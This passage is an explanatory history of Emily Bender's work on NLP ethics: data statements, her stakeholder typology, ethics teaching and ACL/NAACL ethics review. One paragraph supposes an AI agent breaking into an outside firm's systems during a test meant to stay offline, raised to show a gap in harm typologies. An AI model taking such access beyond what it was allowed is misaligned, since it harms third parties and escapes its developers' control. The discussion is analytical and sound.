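- Policy makers require automated systems to be accessible to speakers of every variety in the community.

To address stereotypes, she asked developers to treat training text as statements by particular people, not as common sense. Buyers should consider which biases their intended use might amplify, and consumers should remember that the output combines many people's viewpoints. She wanted the public to press for transparency and policy makers to require it.

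These duties depend on one another. Buyers and consumers can't answer their questions unless the developer publishes something about the data. The job applicant can do little except campaign as a member of the public, so their protection depends on a careful employer or a legal requirement. Sharing the work also makes it easy for each party to wait for the others.

### Where documentation helps

An invented example shows how far a data statement can go. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 8% of words wrong for speakers of variety A and 24% for speakers of variety B. If everyone says about the same amount, the overall error rate depends on the mix of speakers:

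overall error = (share of A × 8%) + (share of B × 24%)

The developer's test set is 95% A, so the published error rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 24% = 8.8%. A clinic buys the system for its telephone line, where half the callers speak B. The clinic's error rate will be 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 24% = 16%, nearly twice the published rate, and for callers who speak B it will be 24%.

The clinic would learn from a data statement that only one in twenty test speakers used variety B. That would give it reason to doubt the 8.8%, but it could not work out the 16%, because a system that works equally well for both varieties could produce the same published figure. The clinic would need separate error rates for A and B, or a trial with its own callers. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, document this kind of variation in performance. Even with all this information, the clinic's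 recogniser would work badly for half its callers until someone collected more speech in variety B and retrained it.

Bender similarly told her audience that data statements are "not a panacea" and named two problems they probably won't help with. One is the effect of giving virtual assistants female personas, which users then order about. The persona is a design decision, so describing the training data does not change it. The other is the loss of privacy when a system classifies people by identity based on how they write. This harm may be greatest when the system works well, because an accurate classifier can reveal in one setting what a person chose to disclose only in another.

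She was more hopeful about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. If people could see that a dataset consists of certain people talking about certain topics for a certain purpose, they might treat the output as pattern matching rather than an expert's decision. Her slides cite research on the bias, but no test of whether documentation reduces it. The West Bank arrest suggests a difficulty, because a data statement appears in a paper or a manual, and the officers who acted on a translated caption would probably never have opened it. A warning beside the translation would have been more likely to reach them.

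Very large datasets pose a further difficulty for documentation. In late 2020 talks again titled *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology*, Bender (2020) discussed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 under the heading "Too big to document = too big to deploy?" She asked how people could safely use a model if its success depends on more text than anyone can properly describe. Her question assumes that safe use requires thorough documentation. A developer might answer that testing the finished model matters more, though tests can miss a problem that nobody knew to look for.

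### Who was missing

In Cambridge, Bender called the typology preliminary and not exhaustive. Its most surprising omission was annotators, whom she and Friedman had counted as direct stakeholders only months earlier, along with everyone else who helps create a system. The 2019 groups cover only people who use a system or experience its effects. The 2018 definition also made the speakers in a dataset direct stakeholders, whereas the 2019 typology made contributors to a broad corpus indirect ones.

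By 16 September 2020, Bender had replaced the scheme's three indirect groups with two, harm to a community and harm to an individual. On 7 October 2020, a Maryland version of *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology* (Bender, 2020) added a row for people involved in developing the technology, with annotators and crowdworkers on the direct side and "unwitting data contributors" on the indirect side. Bender still used the September four-group version in the University of Washington course *Societal Impacts of NLP* (2021).

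Bender's 2024 slides, which credit the scheme to a 2023 article by Alexandra D'Arcy and Bender, give separate examples of harm to annotators: poor or withheld pay, traumatic material without enough psychological support, and recruitment of prisoners and minors. The slides also cover energy use, which the Cambridge version did not. Bender lists the electricity, water and rare minerals that ever larger models consume as a harm to communities, and notes that environmental damage reaches marginalised communities first.

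The later version covers more people, but its categories are harder to tell apart. The 2019 categories described how an indirect stakeholder came into contact with a system. The later ones describe how many people the harm affects, which is often a matter of opinion. Sweeney's advertisements were reclassified as a harm to a community in 2020, and by 2024 the underrated restaurant appeared under both headings.

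Some possible harms still have no obvious place in the typology. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an outside firm's systems during a security test that its developer had meant to keep offline. The firm would be an indirect stakeholder by definition, but it would not be the subject of a query or a stereotype, and the harm would not come from anything it had contributed to a dataset. The 2024 version could perhaps count the firm under harm to individuals, but it lists that category under use of the technology, and the break-in would have happened during a test. Bender's examples mostly involve systems that produce or classify language, where the harm comes from errors or from what people do with the output, whereas an agent can do damage before anyone has read its output.

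In 2019 Bender warned that language models could produce realistic text, "in English at least", with no grounding in facts, and that readers might take it for statements a person had publicly committed to. She was describing OpenAI's GPT-2, released that February. Current models write well in many languages and can look up sources and run programs to check their work. Her description of ungrounded text therefore fits them much less well, but readers can still mistake their output for a person's commitment.

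### Sorting by harm instead

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) divides 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; leaks of private or dangerous information; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from conversation with a human-like system; and harms from automation, unequal access and environmental costs. It describes the mechanism behind each area and marks whether each risk has already occurred or is only anticipated, which Bender's typology does not do.

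The two schemes divide the same problems differently. Weidinger and colleagues treat poor performance for some social groups as a single risk, while Bender spreads it over several groups of people. But her "subject of stereotypes" covers both biased training text and female assistants, which they place in separate areas because one comes from data and the other from product design. Their scheme is more useful to an engineer looking for where a problem starts, while hers is better for deciding whom to consult and makes it harder to overlook people who never use the product.

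Each scheme has gaps that the other fills. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind deliberately left out annotators' working conditions because they were concerned with operating models, not training them. Their scheme has a whole area for malicious uses, which Bender's 2019 typology barely covers. Neither scheme has a good place for an accidental break-in by an AI agent, because DeepMind's malicious uses category requires a person who intends harm.

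### Revision and uptake

In May 2020, Bender, Friedman and Angelina McMillan-Major, who continued the project in her doctoral dissertation, ran a workshop to find out how data statements worked when other people used them. They moved it online because of the pandemic. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) reports that 38 people from 16 countries met for two hours on each of three days and brought 29 datasets, just over half of them in varieties of English. One participant interviewed another about a dataset, field by field, and the answers became the draft of its data statement.

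The drafts showed weaknesses in the form. Participants put general introductions in the curation rationale because it came first. People with translation data had to describe two languages in fields meant for one. Many also used "recording quality" for problems unrelated to audio recording, such as broken links to online posts. The second version, released in 2021, has 15 fields, including new ones for limitations and ethical review. Participants also suggested generating statements automatically, but McMillan-Major and colleagues declined because they believe the benefit comes partly from having to think about the data.

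A third version followed in 2024 and has 17 fields. It draws on McMillan-Major's work with Deaf and Indigenous communities, and it replaces "speakers" with "language users" to include people who sign. McMillan-Major and Bender now also present the form as a planning tool to use before anyone collects data.

There is little evidence of how widely data statements are used. McMillan-Major and Bender write that there was "significant interest and uptake" in the two years after publication, but they give no figure. In 2021 and 2022, the datasets track of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, recommended that authors document their data with a data statement or one of two alternatives. One alternative was the datasheet, a more general form that Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed in 2018. McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledge the datasheet's "high degree of uptake". The paper that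 introduced it had more than 1,000 citations by the time they wrote, which shows that researchers know about the form but not whether they fill it in.

It is also unclear whether data statements reduce bias. McMillan-Major and colleagues list this among their open research questions, six years after the original proposal. The closest evidence they cite is a 2021 study by Karen Boyd, which found that datasheets helped machine-learning engineers notice ethical problems in training data. The engineers would still have to fix those problems or persuade someone else to.

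## Ethics in teaching and peer review, 2020 to 2026

Bender taught her seminar again in autumn 2019, 2021 and 2023, and twice in 2025. The University of Washington's *Teaching* page lists the 2017 and 2019 courses with "Ethics" in the title, the 2021 course as "Societal Impacts of NLP", and the courses from 2023 on as "Societal Impacts of Language Technology". In a 2021 episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent, *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Bender repeated her point that the word "ethics" can sound like an accusation. That is a possible reason for the new title, though she was not talking about the course.

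The ACL also lists courses on the subject taught by Ryan Georgi at the University of Washington in 2018 and 2019. Yulia Tsvetkov, who had taught "Computational Ethics for NLP" with Alan Black at Carnegie Mellon since 2018, taught a similar course in Washington's computer science department in winter 2022. In autumn 2026, the university used the course number of Bender's seminar for a different one, "Operationalizing Ethics in AI". The University of Washington's *LING 575 C* (2026) names no instructor for it. Bender was running the computational linguistics laboratory that term, before a sabbatical.

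### What the 2025 course asked of students

In the winter 2025 course, students began by writing a page on what they already knew and a page on what they wanted to learn. At the end they added about three pages on what they had learned and two on how they would apply it. The largest assignment was a six-to-eight-page paper worth 45 points. The University of Washington's *Ling 575* (2025) slides suggest either analyzing how a system's errors differ between groups of people or studying an existing NLP task using value sensitive design. Students handed in a proposal, an outline and a draft, and commented on a partner's draft before finishing their own.

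Students also completed two short exercises. One was a piece of science communication, for which the 2021 options included an op-ed, a letter to the editor and a lesson plan. The other was an ethical considerations section, the part of a paper where authors discuss the risks of their work and how they treated the people involved. In 2021 this was one of several exercises students could vote for, but by 2023 it was required. In 2025 students brought a draft to the class on policy and guidelines and handed in the finished section four days later. The exercise prepared them to write the kind of section that conferences had by then begun to encourage.

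Bender dropped the weeks she had set aside for philosophy in 2017. She kept the week on value sensitive design and added one on systems that generate text and images and on the habit of describing machines as if they were people. The class also discussed whether anyone had acted on the field's earlier calls to action, and how to measure whether value sensitive design helps.

### The case for compulsory ethics

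Bender, Dirk Hovy and Xanda Schofield, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, taught a tutorial for other teachers at the ACL's 2020 annual meeting. In *Integrating Ethics into the NLP Curriculum* (2020), they argued that every NLP student should study ethics as a core part of the degree, not as an elective. They reasoned that people who have never worked through an ethical problem in NLP are easily overwhelmed by one and then do nothing.

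The tutorial covered dual use, bias and privacy, with exercises that a teacher could add to an existing course. In a dual-use exercise, an LGBTQ student wants to build a program that distinguishes the language of LGBTQ people from that of heterosexual people, and the class has to decide how to respond. The student means well and has access to the data, but someone else could use the same program to out people.

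The privacy exercise has a more definite answer. Students consider a simple naive Bayes classifier trained on part of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. For each of five messages, they try to work out whether it was in the training data and how certain they can be. The classifier relies on counts of how often each word occurred in each group's training messages, so rare words are the best evidence if students can see the counts. For example, if a surname occurs in only one message in the whole collection, a count above zero shows that the message was in the training data.

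It is harder when two messages share the surname. Suppose the developer picked a tenth of all messages at random and the surname's count is one. Then one of the two messages was in the training data and the other was not:

this message in, the other out: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

this message out, the other in: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The two cases are equally likely, so the surname alone does not settle the question. But suppose the message contains three rare words, each of which also occurs in a different other message, and all three have a count of one:

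this message in, the other three out: 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729

this message out, the other three in: 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009

The probability that this message was in the training data is now 0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0009), or about 99%. The numbers are invented, but they show why deleting names may not be enough to protect people. A few unusual words can reveal that someone's message was in the data, even if nobody publishes the message.

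Bender and colleagues ended by advising teachers to encourage students to ask questions instead of treating ethics as a checklist. They also acknowledged that courses are hard to change quickly. Bender's own seminar remained an elective. In *ChatGPT, Ethics & Careers in Computational Linguistics*, an August 2023 University of Washington interview, she said that the master's programme also introduced ethics at orientation and returned to it in all the core classes. She had added a laboratory session on how to prepare to be a whistleblower if it became necessary.

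It is not clear that any of this changes what students do later. Bender and colleagues mention that teachers had already tried some of the exercises, but they report no results. In the 2023 interview, Bender expressed the hope that graduates could be the ones at work who warn that a product might turn out racist. The papers that students write at the start and end of the seminar come closest to a before-and-after test, but students write them for a grade, and the last part is about what they intend to do. A better test would compare the later work of graduates who did and did not take the seminar, and account for the first group having chosen to take it.

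In the same interview, Bender called "AI doomerism", the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, a well-funded fringe view. She contrasted it with "actual risks", such as people trusting a chatbot's medical advice, or getting a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor. People who take both kinds of risk seriously reply that present harms are not evidence against future ones, and that a warning should be judged on its arguments, regardless of who funds it.

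### From a code to a review

In March 2020 the ACL adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), more than three years after Margaret Mitchell had raised the idea of a code at the ACL's business meeting. The ACL reworded the clause on violations. Under its version, members should encourage everyone in the field to follow the code and consider reporting breaches, which "may result in remedial action". Everyone who registered for the ACL's 2026 meeting agreed to the same code.

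A conference has more influence over researchers than this, because it decides whose papers to publish. EMNLP 2020, a large annual meeting on empirical methods, was the first ACL conference to mention the code in its call for papers. Karën Fort and Hovy were its ethics chairs, but the organisers called them in only after ordinary reviewing was over. The two chairs examined 15 papers.

Bender and Fort had more time to prepare for the 2021 conference of the North American chapter, NAACL. They started in September 2020 and recruited 38 reviewers. Including the two of them, the committee represented 22 countries. Nobody reviewed papers from the country where they worked, to lower the risk of repercussions for committee members. A month before the submission deadline, Bender and Fort published guidance for authors. The conference let authors add an ethical considerations section beyond the normal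 page limit, but did not require one.

The scientific reviewers flagged 156 papers for the ethics committee, about 8% of submissions. Bender and Fort removed the flags that seemed to be mistakes, most of which had no written reason, leaving 113 papers. Two committee members reviewed each paper. They looked for problems in the research and in how the paper described it, such as language that treats gender or race as a fixed essence, and suggested improvements.

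Bender and Fort then made recommendations on the 30 papers that were not already likely to be rejected. Their report for NAACL lists 11 to accept as they were, 15 to accept on conditions and 4 to reject on ethical grounds. The programme chairs, who ran the conference's scientific side, made the decisions for the main track. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they accepted seven papers on conditions and later rejected one of them. Some of the 15 papers recommended for conditional acceptance failed on scientific grounds, but the published accounts do not explain the rest of the gap.

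### Why the chairs preferred teaching to punishment

Bender and Fort mainly wanted to teach authors and reviewers, because the field had little experience with ethical questions. They thought it made no sense to divide papers into ethical and unethical ones, and that no process could catch every bad paper. The committee therefore also reviewed papers with poor scientific scores, whose authors could use the advice in later work. Bender and Fort hoped that ordinary reviewers would eventually consider a paper's effects on society as routinely as its methods.

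They thought the field had settled some questions. Authors who pay people to label data should report the pay and explain how they know it is fair, and those whose work is computationally intensive should publish its energy use. On gender, they referred authors to Brian Larson's advice from the 2017 workshop. They were less sure about text that researchers copy from websites against the terms of service. For that year, they distinguished between reusing an existing collection and gathering a new one to distribute.

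The programme chairs, Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, valued the review but thought it came too late. Their *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (2021) reproduces a conditional acceptance letter in which authors were asked to discuss how their technology might fail, who would be harmed, whether it works equally well for different groups and how someone could misuse it. Authors can meet most of these requests by adding a few paragraphs. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues admitted that some papers needed the research itself rethought, and Bender and Fort had made a similar point about data collected in violation of people's privacy.

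Hakkani-Tur and colleagues wanted to leave such decisions to institutional review boards, the university committees that approve research on people before it starts. They wanted the universities' lawyers to handle questions about terms of service. A board can spend months on a study and discuss it with the researchers, but a conference has a few weeks. Bender and Fort replied that a board decides whether research should go ahead, while an ethics review decides whether it should be published. The programme chairs considered these essentially the same question.

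The boards are better placed to protect people who take part in a study. But they are a poor substitute for ethics review when a paper uses existing text and has no participants, since there may be no study on people to approve. The person at risk may be someone like Latanya Sweeney, whom a finished system harms years later. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues also recognised that some authors have no board or legal department, and suggested that the ACL could set up a standing board for them.

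### What later conferences took over

The ACL's annual meeting that August had its own ethics chairs, Schofield, Min-Yen Kan and Malvina Nissim. ACL's *Ethics Review Questions* took most of its text from the version Bender and Fort had written for NAACL. For new datasets, reviewers had to check whether the paper explained how the authors had respected copyright and privacy and paid annotators fairly. For experiments, the paper had to describe the data well enough for readers to see which populations the technology would suit, which is also the purpose of a data statement. For products, reviewers considered harm from correct results as well as from errors and misuse. The last group of questions covered identity, including whether people had stated their own identities or researchers had guessed them.

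Ethics chairs have since entered their own figures in ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. The conferences with figures are these:

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditional acceptance | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 |
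| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are not comparable, so they cannot show a trend. At least one row must be wrong, because EMNLP 2021 could not have conditionally accepted 145 papers after reviewing only 76. The NAACL 2021 row gives recommendations, not decisions. The EMNLP 2023 row lists two rejections, but the chairs noted beside it that in the end no paper was rejected for ethical reasons. The 51 conditional acceptances at ACL 2024 include papers with minor problems. Several conferences have no figures, and the list omits the number of submissions, so a larger count may only mean a larger conference.

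The EACL 2026 zeros are also uncertain. Nedjma Ousidhoum, the ethics chair, first met the programme chairs after they had sent the acceptance notices, and learned only then that there had been no conditional acceptances. Some of the people deciding on papers may still have used the ethics reviews.

### Needless flags and box-ticking

Authors had to complete a checklist on ethics and reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) for their papers to appear at NAACL 2022. Mieskes, who had suggested a checklist at the 2017 workshop, helped to prepare it with Jesse Dodge, Anna Rogers, Amanda Stent and the ACL's ethics committee. The programme chairs explained in NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* that reviewers had been flagging papers inconsistently, and that ethics should not be an afterthought with a separate review.

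A checklist invites box-ticking, and Bender, Hovy and Schofield had warned teachers of this two years earlier. The NAACL chairs answered that authors had to point to the section of the paper where they discussed each matter, and that the checklist was a first step in educating them. These pointers make empty answers easier to catch if reviewers follow them. They work best for facts such as annotators' pay, and less well for the question of who might be harmed, because authors can simply point to a vague paragraph.

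Needless flags have been a problem from the start, and they take up volunteers' time. Bender and Fort asked reviewers to give a reason or withdraw the flag. At ACL 2021, 110 of the 195 papers had common problems, so the chairs used standard wording for them. By 2024 the ACL's shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, had issued guidelines on when to flag a paper. Reviewers still flagged 391 papers for ACL 2024, of which the chairs reviewed only 56.

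Flagging a minor problem can still be useful. At ACL 2025, the chairs reviewed 154 papers and found no real issue in 24 and minor ones in 68. Flagging those 68 gave their authors useful advice, which is worthwhile if the purpose is to teach. But if the purpose is to stop harmful research, most of the effort went on papers that did not need stopping.

### Who did the work

Bender chaired NAACL's executive board in 2016 and 2017, according to EPIC's *Emily M. Bender*. She was president of the ACL in 2024, after it had adopted the code, the first ethics reviews and the authors' checklist, so her presidency cannot explain them. Her clearest contribution to peer review is the NAACL 2021 process, which she designed with Fort. The ACL's annual meeting then reused the questions from that process.

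People other than Bender did much of the continuing work. Bender appears once in the ACL's list of conference ethics chairs, while Fort, Hovy and Mieskes each appear three times. When the ACL set up a permanent ethics committee, it made Fort, Kan and Tsvetkov the chairs until the end of 2026. The first members included Hovy and Nissim but not Bender.
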